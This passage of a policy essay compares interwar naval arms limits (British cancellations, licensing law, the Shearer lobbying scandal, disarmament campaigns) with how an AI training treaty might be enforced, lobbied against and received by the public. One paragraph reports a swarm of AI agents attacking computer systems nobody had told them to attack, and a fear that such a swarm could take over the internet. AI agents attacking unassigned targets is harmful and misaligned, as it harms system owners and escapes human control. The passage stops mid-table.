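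In 1929 the U.S. Congress authorized new cruisers and an aircraft carrier but let the president suspend the work if the country joined another naval agreement.

### How Britain cancelled four battlecruisers

The battlecruiser orders went to yards that badly needed work. In October 1921 John Brown's yard at Clydebank was spending less than half as much on labor as a year earlier, because shipowners had halted work on their liners. John Brown, Fairfield and Beardmore, all on the Clyde, each won an order for one battlecruiser, and Swan Hunter on the Tyne won the fourth. Within weeks the Admiralty suspended all four orders. Peebles estimates that Clydeside lost work for about 18,000 men.

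The government needed no new law to withdraw its orders for the ships, since it was the customer. In December 1921 a member of Parliament asked what compensation the builders and their workmen would get. Leo Amery, the Admiralty's junior minister, replied that it would not be in the public interest to discuss this yet (Hansard, 1921). The Admiralty cancelled the ships in February 1922. By 10 April it had paid out £935,218 (Hansard, 1922), all but about £60,000 of it for material that the two replacement battleships would need anyway.

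The Admiralty also compensated a few warship builders for lost profits and overheads on broken contracts. A minister confirmed this in Hansard (1922) but gave no names or amounts, so some of the money may have gone to other yards. Hansard (1926) records the final figures for the battlecruisers. Building them would have cost about £30 million, and cancelling them cost about £2 million, less than 7 percent of that.

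The shipyards fared worse. Hansard (1922) records that the Admiralty gave the contracts for the two replacement battleships to the lowest bidders. None of the four yards that had lost battlecruiser orders won one. From November 1923 the Admiralty paid armor makers an allowance to keep their plants going, but the total was only enough for three firms. Beardmore closed its Clyde shipyard, Dalmuir, in 1930.

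The United States stopped work just as quickly on the *Washington*, a ship much closer to completion. Construction ended on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing, with the ship nearly 76 percent complete, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. The navy later sank the hull as a gunnery target. TIME's *18th Mensiversary* lists 24 other American ships, finished and unfinished, that had cost $197 million and brought in $2.3 million as scrap. Taxpayers had already paid for those ships, so no private owner lost an asset.

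### The treaty's rules for builders and sellers

Cancelling its own orders did not fulfil all of a government's promises. The treaty also banned oversized warships built "within the jurisdiction" of a member, whoever the buyer was. Four articles dealt with other countries' ships, according to the British government's official text of the treaty (1924):

- Article XV let members' yards build warships for outsiders, within the size and gun limits that applied to members.
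- Article XVI made the member tell the others when a yard signed such a contract and when it laid the keel, and give the ship's dimensions.
- Article XVII stopped a member at war from taking over a warship that its yards were building for someone else. Britain had done this in 1914 with the *Erin*, an Ottoman battleship built by Vickers, as Navy General Board notes.
- Article XVIII forbade members to give, sell or otherwise transfer their warships to any foreign navy.

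The rule on transfers was stricter than the rule on building new ships, probably because the members had dozens of surplus battleships and a country that bought a few would have had a battle fleet at once.

Britain had to pass a law to enforce these promises. The minister who introduced the bill admitted, in Hansard (1922), that the government had no power to stop a private firm from building any ship it liked. Under the new law, nobody could build, arm or deliver a warship without an Admiralty licence. Applicants had to submit their designs, and Admiralty staff could enter a yard and search a ship. Offenders risked a fine of up to £100, two years in prison and the loss of the ship, and directors who knew of the offence were liable too. The Admiralty could refuse a licence only to carry out the treaty. It also made the final decision on whether a ship counted as a warship, according to the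 text of the bill in Hansard (1922).

The law did not cover guns, shells or torpedoes made separately from a ship, because the treaty did not cover them either. It also applied based on where a ship was built, regardless of who built it. One member of Parliament, Captain Elliot, warned that German engineers could set up yards in Spain, which had not signed the treaty, and build ships of any size for a South American republic. A British engineer could have joined them without breaking the law.

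### Developers with many customers

AI developers own their models and decide for themselves what to train next. They sell to businesses and individuals worldwide, so no government can stop a training run by refusing to buy from them. In July 2025 the U.S. Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, $200 million is less than 1 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

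An AI treaty would therefore depend on domestic law from the start. Developers would need a licence for any training run above the agreed threshold, and would have to declare their chips and admit inspectors. As with the naval rules on foreign customers, a member would also have to stop its companies from training a forbidden model for a client abroad, as under Article XV, and from transferring such a model's weights abroad, as under Article XVIII. Publishing the weights would amount to transferring them to every country.

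Penalties would need more thought than they got in 1922. A fine of £100 meant nothing to the builder of a £7.5 million battlecruiser, so the real deterrents were prison and the loss of the ship. Seizing an AI model achieves little if someone has kept a copy. A company interested only in profit will break the rule if

*G* > *q* × *P*

where *G* is what the forbidden model would earn, *q* is the chance of being caught, and *P* is the penalty. If the model would earn $10 billion and the chance is one in two, the penalty has to be more than $20 billion. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A treaty law would need to threaten the company's chips and its directors' liberty.

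### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, shows that a treaty can bind private industry on a large scale, even though only states are parties to it. Article VII requires each state to make the banned activities a crime for everyone on its territory and for its citizens anywhere, which closes the gap Elliot had pointed out. Each member also sets up a national authority to collect declarations from companies and pass them to the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

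The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which members may make only in tiny amounts for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that plastics makers now use in bulk. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must declare it, and one that makes more than 200 is open to inspection. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than a day. For Schedule 2 chemicals, which fall between the two, they give 48 hours' notice and can stay for four days.

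The 1998 American law implementing the convention addressed objections that companies might raise. If a plant refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant. If an inspector leaks a company's trade secrets, the company can sue the U.S. government for damages. These provisions took time to put in place, and inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000, three years after the convention took effect. Inspections under an AI agreement would have to begin sooner, because a forbidden training run might take a hundred days.

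Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited thousands of chemical sites, whereas only about a dozen developers work near the AI frontier. Licensing those developers would be a much smaller administrative job, although checking what they do would be technically harder. The convention has been less effective against governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has. An AI treaty modelled on the convention would probably control companies better than it would control a secret government project.

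### American and Chinese powers over developers

Neither Washington nor Beijing yet has a law that limits how much its companies may train.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of companies | Limit on training at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review order, June 2026 | In force | Voluntary government access 30 days before a model's release | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bill in Congress | An end to work on superintelligence and "precursor" systems, and a pause in advanced development | Yes |
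| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | In force | Security assessment and registration of many public services | None |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Draft, with interim registration of exports | A licence to export listed AI technologies | None |

The American government has chosen not to regulate AI, as Ferguson argues. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to create no new federal body to make AI rules and to stop the states from regulating AI development. The June order was a compromise. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an earlier draft would have required companies to give the government access 90 days before release. Even a compulsory review at that stage would come after training and would miss any model a company kept for its own use.

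Some companies have voluntarily gone further. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's AI center, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Ferguson puts the center's budget at $10 million, less than a top AI researcher can earn. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as its employees, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

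Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are in place only because the government requires them. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and perhaps for their next job, are unlikely to challenge it. Karpf is right, and a rival government would have even less reason to rely on such evaluators. Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection by proposing legislation, including compulsory audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

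The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could run a licensing system. Reason magazine argues that the bill's list of "precursor" traits would criminalize today's AI. In 1922, Britain avoided long arguments over definitions by letting the Admiralty decide what a warship was, but the treaty had already given the Admiralty limits in tons and inches.

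American presidents already have some power to compel developers. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A treaty partner would want such requirements set by statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order.

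China's draft controls cover 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. They would restrict deploying listed models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and they exempt technology that is already public. Like Article XVIII, the draft governs what leaves the country, so it would not prevent a Chinese company from training a larger model at home.

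Beijing could quickly impose such a limit on Chinese AI companies if it wanted to. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and destroyed most of a very large industry within months. Dodge and Hochberg's warning that a treaty would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free is therefore about Beijing's willingness to enforce it. The warning has some basis, because outsiders can follow American enforcement through published rules and court cases, while Chinese officials can give and withdraw instructions in private. The United States would need inspections to know whether a Chinese law was having any effect.

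### A problem of legislation

Private ownership of AI companies does not by itself prevent a binding agreement. Britain had to license private shipbuilders to carry out its side of the 1922 treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention relies almost entirely on national laws to bind private companies. State ownership of the fleets did make compliance faster and cheaper, since a navy could stop work on its own ships within days. An AI agreement would have to compensate for slower compliance.

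Congress could pass a licensing law in advance, to take effect once China adopted an equivalent. The 1929 cruiser act is a rough precedent, because it settled, before any agreement existed, what the president could do. An advance law would also let the courts deal early with likely challenges. The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but judges usually allow rules that only make a business less profitable. A ban on publishing model weights might conflict with the right to free speech, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech.

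Compensation could make a limit easier to pass. If the government paid companies 7 percent of the spending they had to abandon, roughly the share Britain lost on its battlecruisers, compensation for a year of investment at the 2026 rate would be up to about $58 billion. It should be much less in practice, because most data centers could still serve customers. Whether Congress would pass any of this over AI companies' objections is harder to answer than whether it has the power to.

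### Whether nationalization would help

A government that owned its AI developers could order them to halt a training run, much as the interwar naval powers halted work on their warships. The developers would also no longer need to satisfy investors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no private company could keep such work secure. Better security would help an agreement, since stolen model weights let others catch up.

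*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state-led race for superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage. The naval record gives this argument some support. The 1934 act of Congress that authorized a large expansion of the U.S. fleet also required government yards to build the first and every alternate ship in most classes. Public ownership did not make construction more open. Japan concealed the construction of both the *Yamato*, built in a state yard, and the *Musashi*, built in a private one.

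State ownership of AI companies might make inspection harder, because governments open civilian sites to inspectors more readily than military ones, and a nationalized developer would probably not count as civilian. Buying the companies would also be expensive, since Anthropic alone was worth considerably more when it listed on the stock market than the United States spends on defense in a year.

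The effects of nationalising AI developers would depend largely on timing. If Washington took over its developers before any talks, Beijing would have good reason to see the move as a weapons programme and to speed up its own. If the two governments had already agreed on limits, they could move the largest training runs to a few public sites that both could inspect. Licensing would give them most of the same control while keeping the companies private.

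## Lobbying by shipbuilders and by AI companies

Congress would have to pass any licensing law that an AI agreement needed, and a formal treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Companies that dislike limits could therefore try to block them in Congress after the negotiations ended. Shipbuilders had the same opportunity between the wars. In 1927 three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the naval conference at Geneva, and the full story became public only when he sued them for more money.

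### The Shearer affair

Shearer appeared in Washington in 1924, calling himself a naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. That year he asked a court to stop the navy from sinking the unfinished battleship *Washington*. He lost, and later admitted that the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst had paid for the case, according to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*.

From late 1926 he worked for Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and American Brown Boveri, the parent of New York Shipbuilding. They hired him first to promote the American merchant fleet and then, the next spring, for Geneva. He spent six weeks there, handing reporters daily sheets of naval statistics. Viscount Bridgeman, who had run the Admiralty at the time, later accused him of stirring up ill feeling against Britain. According to the newspaper report *AGAINST BRITAIN*, Bridgeman recalled that his statement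 that Britain did not dispute the American claim to parity (a navy of equal strength) had been deliberately misrepresented.

When the conference failed, Shearer took the credit. In 1928 he gave members of Congress much the same material in support of a bill for fifteen cruisers. According to *AMERICAN SHIPBUILDERS*, he wrote to the president of Newport News after the bill passed, saying that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill's progress.

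In the summer of 1929 he sued the three companies in New York. The two sides disagreed about what he had already received.

| Amount | Purpose | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | Promoting the merchant fleet | Bethlehem |
| $25,000 | Attending the Geneva conference | Bethlehem |
| About $45,000 | All payments | Clinton Bardo, president of New York Shipbuilding |
| $51,230 | All payments | Shearer |
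| $257,655 | Further fees | Shearer |

In *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), President Herbert Hoover called on the companies to explain themselves. He accepted that any American could campaign openly for a bigger navy, but objected to companies with warship contracts paying someone to do it in secret. Bethlehem then gave its figures in a letter to him. Bardo's total is converted from the £9,350 in the New Zealand Herald's *BIG NAVY PROPAGANDA* (1929).

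A Senate subcommittee took evidence from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930, according to the catalogue entry for the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930). Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, called hiring Shearer "most unwise" and said he learned of it only many months later. Bardo said the companies had wanted only an observer and had not authorized Shearer to join the fight over cruisers. Senator William Borah, whose resolution led to the inquiry, had already asked whether the shipbuilders were "living in an intellectual cave," Time reported.

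Borah's scorn seems fair. Shearer had been a noisy campaigner for years, which made him an odd choice of observer. Bethlehem dropped him after rumors about Geneva reached its top executives in December 1927, but the Senate's Nye Committee (1936) later found that shipbuilders kept paying him into 1929.

According to the New Zealand Herald, Shearer told the senators that Bethlehem had acted because Secretary of State Frank Kellogg threatened to revive a £3 million government lawsuit against the company unless it got rid of Shearer. Shearer was repeating what Bardo had supposedly heard from a Bethlehem executive, so the story is weak evidence.

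### Whether Shearer wrecked the conference

Shearer also told the senators that he did not claim to have broken up the conference, but Time's *Arson* had quoted him as saying that he spent a six-figure sum to do so. He had a motive to exaggerate his role while he was demanding payment and to play it down in front of senators.

Some reporters who had been at Geneva thought Shearer had influence there. Drew Pearson testified that Shearer had seemed a real influence against goodwill between Britain and the United States, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. NAVAL SCANDAL* (1929). Wythe Williams of the New York Times wrote that almost no correspondents felt they could ignore the handouts, and that even British reporters had to admit the figures were correct.

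But the governments had a serious dispute that did not depend on Shearer. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, concludes that the quarrel over cruiser parity was the main reason the conference failed, though not the only one. Most British ministers thought a breakdown was a lesser evil than accepting the American demands. Two years later, with Shearer in disgrace, The Spectator (1929) reported that the experts' disagreement over cruisers was essentially unchanged.

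Szudarek also finds that sensational reporting created suspicion around the talks and made the delegates' work harder. Shearer probably added to that suspicion and may have made a compromise slightly less likely, but the conference would probably have failed even without him.

The companies could have had good reason to hire him even if they expected him to achieve little. The Nye Committee found that the three big yards had $53,744,000 in cruiser orders, which a successful conference would have cut substantially. Suppose the yards expected a 10 percent profit on these orders, or about $5.4 million, and would have lost all of it if the conference succeeded. A $25,000 fee would then have been worth paying if it raised the chance that the conference failed by about half a percentage point.

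### From the scandal to the Nye inquiry

The lawsuit came at a convenient time for Hoover, who was seeking a new naval agreement with Britain, and The Spectator remarked that he was well aware of this. In a message that appears with Hoover's *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William B. Shearer* (1929), Congressman J. V. McClintic was angry that Shearer had often lobbied him for a billion-dollar building bill without revealing who was paying.

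The Senate hearings ended ten days before the London conference opened in January 1930. Any shipbuilder who opposed the new treaty in public would have reminded people of Shearer. It is hard to tell how much this helped the treaty, because there were no opinion polls and both governments already wanted an agreement.

The scandal also provided material for a much larger investigation by a Senate committee, set up in 1934 under Gerald Nye to examine the arms industry. The main cause of the investigation was disillusionment with the First World War, according to the library guide *The Nye Committee (Special Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry), 1934-1936*, but the committee returned to Shearer in its hearings on shipbuilding. It found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit arms, and found that some had actively opposed almost all such proposals.

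Some of that opposition was quieter than Shearer's and probably more effective. Before a 1925 conference on the arms trade, the chemical company du Pont and other manufacturers raised their objections at a meeting at the Commerce Department. The American delegation then got the draft agreement weakened in two important respects. Du Pont's representatives later said that the final text would not hamper manufacturers "materially."

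Nye failed to get the arms industry nationalized, although the Senate Historical Office credits his committee with inspiring three neutrality acts. Shipbuilders kept lobbying. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of Bath Iron Works in Maine asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a war-scare story about Japan. The paper that first printed the story had already discredited its source.

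### Why the yards did not stop the 1922 treaty

Surprise partly explains the difference between shipbuilders' lobbying in 1921 and in 1927. Hughes read out his list of ships to be scrapped without warning in November 1921, and the powers signed a treaty within three months. The yards had more time to prepare in 1927, because Coolidge issued his invitation in February for a conference in June.

The yards also depended heavily on the navy's orders. The navy could manage without any one company because, as the Nye Committee noted, it made most of its own guns and built half the battleships itself. This dependence made open opposition risky, but it did not prevent secret opposition, since the yards were about as dependent in 1927, when they hired Shearer.

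Public distrust of arms makers, which was common after the war, probably had a similar effect. It would have made a campaign for more battleships under the shipbuilders' own names easy to attack. That would also explain why the companies did not publicize their connection with Shearer.

The shipbuilding that the treaty did not limit may have mattered more. The yards had recently received $149 million in destroyer contracts, and Bethlehem and New York Shipbuilding later converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into aircraft carriers. The navy could still order as many cruisers as Congress would fund. By 1927 cruisers were the yards' best hope of large naval orders, and the Geneva conference might limit cruisers too.

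### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spend far more than the shipbuilders did, and mostly in public. Much of the money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and later said it had raised more than $125 million. It supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

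A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money goes to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

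Both networks were more cautious after that. By late October, the AI groups had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Their largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future in support of Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina in November. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline." Public First had more success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

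In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. AI and cryptocurrency groups had backed the losing side in nine of them. Cryptocurrency groups provided about two-thirds of the combined money, so this is only a rough measure of how AI money performed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

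The industry may still have gained influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same practice among cryptocurrency groups as a way to reward loyal politicians and improve a group's apparent success rate. Politicians who were sure to win may be grateful for the money anyway. The groups were also fighting over domestic rules, so the results are weak evidence of how senators would vote on a treaty.

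Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's article, says the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The Nye Committee found no arms maker that supported limits, but Amodei, the head of one leading AI developer, has asked for them. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12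 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Some forms of the second need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November he said the third step would leave American export controls on China in place.

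Critics see self-interest in such proposals. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's abilities and of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit one's own company. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index in November, and a slower pace for everyone could help preserve its lead. Amodei argues that developers can coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage.

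A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Hughes's plan served American interests, but the other powers could accept it because it also bound the United States. Amodei's proposal should likewise be judged by whether it binds Anthropic. Letting in evaluators is a small burden for Anthropic, so its support for a binding limit that delayed a model it wanted to sell would be better evidence of sincerity.

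### Whether lobbying is a separate barrier

Shearer's $51,230 would be worth roughly $1 million today. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in this election cycle, about 0.01 percent of what five large American companies expect to invest this year. The Geneva fee was about 0.05 percent of the yards' cruiser orders. The comparison is rough because the AI figure includes money from supporters of regulation and leaves out ordinary lobbying. Even so, the industry could afford to spend many times more if a treaty threatened its data centers.

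AI companies are unpopular, as the shipbuilders were. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links anger over data centers to Democratic victories. But unlike the shipbuilders, AI companies have hundreds of millions of users who might object to losing access to their products. They also depend much less on government orders.

The amount of lobbying depends mainly on commercial value, since companies will pay more to defend a more profitable business. A limit that left most AI services alone would provoke less opposition. But the amount of lobbying is a less reliable guide to its effect. The battleship work that shipyards lost under the 1922 Washington treaty was probably worth more than the cruiser work at stake at the 1927 Geneva conference, yet the yards did not stop the treaty.

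The rules for approving an agreement give lobbyists an advantage unrelated to commercial value. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. An industry that loses most of its election contests could therefore still block a treaty. A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses to approve the agreement as ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did with the 1972 limits on missiles. Companies could still ask for exemptions, much as du Pont did in 1925, and few voters would notice an exemption made by changing the definition of a training run.

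Corporate lobbying is mainly an American barrier to agreement. Chinese companies may lobby officials in private, but they cannot fund an election campaign against the Communist Party, and the Chinese government's destruction of the tutoring industry suggests that their commercial value gives them little protection. An American president therefore has more reason to copy Harding, who put the Senate leaders of both parties on the delegation to the Washington conference. These senators helped negotiate the treaty before shipbuilders could ask them to vote against it.

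## War weariness, disarmament campaigns and public concern about AI

Harding had to satisfy voters as well as senators. As president-elect in December 1920, he called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine," according to The National Interest. Eleven months later his secretary of state offered to scrap thirty American capital ships. The wish to save money explains part of the change, and an organized public campaign against armaments explains much of the rest.

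### Borah's resolution

On 14 December 1920 Senator William Borah, an Idaho Republican who had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations, introduced a resolution asking the president to negotiate with Britain and Japan to halve naval building for five years. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) welcomed it as an answer to Japan, which had refused to accept League limits while the United States was not bound by them and planned a much bigger navy. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was meanwhile warning a House committee against any "naval holiday."

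Congress took six months to agree to Borah's request for a conference. On 28 April 1921 the House heavily defeated an amendment that would have held up money for the 1916 building programme until Harding called a conference, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Appropriations*. On 25 May the Senate unanimously added Borah's request to the naval spending bill. The Taranaki Daily News' *Disarmament* (1921) reported that there was no debate because the administration had dropped its opposition. The House followed at the end of June by 330 votes to 4, according to a cable in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Harding had told the House Republican leader that he cared more about Congress's favorable attitude than about the request's wording.

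The April amendment could have stopped work on the ships, whereas Borah's was only a request for talks. Members who would never have voted to halt construction of a battleship could support it with little political risk. But such a lopsided vote was hard for a president to ignore, and Harding approached the other powers in July.

### Women's clubs, churches and unions

Much of the pressure on Congress came from local groups. The Congressional Record (1921) lists a women's club in Williston, North Dakota, that opposed further military spending and wanted an international conference. A men's club at a Connecticut church asked for "real disarmament." On 11 November, the day before the conference opened, the National Council of Women thanked Harding on behalf of ten million organized women in its *Resolutions by the Delegates of the Biennial Session* (1921).

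Seventeen organizations met on 8 September 1921 to coordinate the campaign and created what became the National Council for the Limitation of Armaments. They included farmers, teachers, Quakers, and Protestant, Catholic and Jewish groups. Frederick Libby, who had done relief work in Europe after the war, ran the council's office from October. According to Marabell's *Frederick Libby and the American Peace Movement, 1921-1941*, Libby thought the "forces of war" influenced governments because they were organized, so he set out to organize their opponents. The council sent speakers around the country and gave its members pamphlets and books.

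The Women's Trade Union League was the only labor body at the September meeting. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, started a separate organization, the General Committee on the Limitation of Armament, by inviting 150 people to a meeting in Washington on 18 and 19 October. Its members included leaders of the letter carriers' and railway clerks' unions.

By 15 December the committee that gathered public opinion for the American delegation had received letters and resolutions on behalf of about 12 million people, nearly all in favor of naval reductions. That was about 11 percent of the population, equivalent to some 38 million Americans today. The true number of supporters was probably lower, because many resolutions came from organizations that spoke for all their members, and a woman who belonged to a church, a club and a temperance society might have been counted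 three times.

The campaigners also disagreed about how much to ask for. On 11 December, the social reformer Jane Addams chaired a mass meeting of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in Washington. According to the Jane Addams Digital Edition's *Mass Meeting Demands All Nations in Alliance* (1921), several hundred people then marched to protest against the conference's plan for a four-power agreement in the Pacific. Balch and Mead replied the next day that the march was against war, not the conference (*Emily Greene Balch and Lucia Ames Mead to the Editor*, 1921). Their quick correction suggests they did not want to appear hostile to negotiations their own movement had demanded.

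### How Harding and Hughes used public opinion

Harding wanted a proposal "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country that he was sincere, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who discussed the plan with him, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept it, but thought a refusal would put the blame on them. Harding also expected that a refusal would help him get money for new ships, so he stood to gain at home whether or not the conference succeeded.

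Hughes kept the campaigners at a distance. On the advice of Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, he had Harding appoint an advisory committee to represent the public. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) finds that the committee excluded pacifists and most other members of peace groups, and shielded Hughes from direct criticism. Four of its 21 members were women, and ten were current or former officials. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, one member later said that the delegation had relied on the committee only slightly.

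Hughes took more trouble over the press. In *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, Raza (2022) shows how Hughes and Harding courted reporters, partly to outflank Borah and partly to avoid repeating Wilson's failure to win public and Senate support for the Treaty of Versailles. Reporters could attend only seven of the 59 official sessions, including the opening, where Hughes read out his list of ships. Most members of Congress had front-row seats, and they shouted for the foreign delegates to respond. Newspapers across the country called the speech a bombshell.

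This publicity also limited what Hughes could concede. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant navy secretary, wrote in his diary that the Americans refused to adjust the tonnage ratio for differences in British ship design because of public opinion. Newspapers had already printed Hughes's simple figures, so any change might have looked like a retreat.

Britain made a similar appeal to Americans when it tried to abolish the submarine. Hughes also cited public opinion to justify keeping submarines with some limits. Voters wanted fewer weapons, but governments could still argue about which ones to cut.

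### Why the pressure faded

The journalist Ida Tarbell, who covered the conference, wrote in *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (Tarbell, 1922) that great peace ventures "have been born of wars fought rather than of wars that might be fought." She thought that once the threat had passed, governments would leave the subject of peace to a few tireless private groups.

She was largely right about the navy. As Fanning describes, the treaty reduced the pressure because Americans thought it had made further large naval spending unnecessary. Congress still authorized eight large cruisers in 1924 but did not yet fund them. Few people were alarmed when the Geneva conference failed in 1927. The Los Angeles Times wrote "So now for a naval race!" when Japan walked out of the London talks in January 1936.

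The peace movement was still active in 1930, when women's groups took petitions to the first London conference, including 180,000 signatures from Japan. But governments were most willing to accept a drastic plan soon after the war. Wilson let more than two years of that period pass because he wanted to keep building warships while the United States remained outside the League. Hughes signed the Washington treaty fourteen months after Borah introduced his resolution, and the Senate approved it the next month.

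### Public opinion in Britain and Japan

British newspapers were free to attack the navy, and they mostly attacked its cost. Lord Northcliffe, who owned several of them, called new battleships "probably useless," and his brother Lord Rothermere attacked government "squandermania." On 30 May 1921, a member of Parliament asked the prime minister, Lloyd George, to stop new warship construction and let Parliament pass a resolution like Borah's (Hansard, 1921). Lloyd George answered that no American invitation had arrived yet. Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in Britain, where the main peace group put its hopes in the League.

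Japanese campaigners had less freedom. Only about three million men, out of a population of some 56 million, could vote. Police could break up meetings and officials could ban newspaper articles. The law also kept women out of political meetings until 1922.

Ozaki Yukio, a member of Japan's parliament, campaigned for naval limits. Parliament overwhelmingly rejected his resolution in February 1921, so he toured the country and asked his audiences to return postcards with their views. More than 30,000 people did, and over 90 percent of them favored limits. His audiences were not a representative sample of the country, but his campaign persuaded more politicians to support talks. Yajima Kajiko, the 89-year-old leader of a Christian women's organization, took a petition from about 10,000 Japanese women to Washington.

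Other Japanese peace groups depended on the authorities. The League of Nations Association of Japan endorsed the conference in September 1921, according to a cable in Papers Past. It had good access to ministers but relied on government subsidies. Fanning records that the foreign ministry gave it 100,000 yen in 1924–25. Such a group could help a government that already wanted a treaty, but it would have struggled to oppose a government that did not want one.

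Supporting naval limits also became dangerous in Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi was shot in November 1930, weeks after winning final approval for the London treaty, and later died of his wounds. Public debate in Japan had helped a willing government reach an agreement in 1921, but in the 1930s that debate was too poorly protected to preserve the agreement.

### What Americans want from AI policy

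Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent chose "too fast," with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans giving that answer. Only 8 percent thought development was too slow.

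*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half gave competition with China that much importance. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and 67 percent disapprove of his handling of AI. He might therefore benefit politically at home from proposing mutual limits, much as Harding did.

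But people who think AI is moving too fast may want different things. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their main concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job losses. The most direct remedies for these concerns are mostly domestic.

| Worry | Most direct remedy | Effect of an international cap on training |
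|---|---|---|
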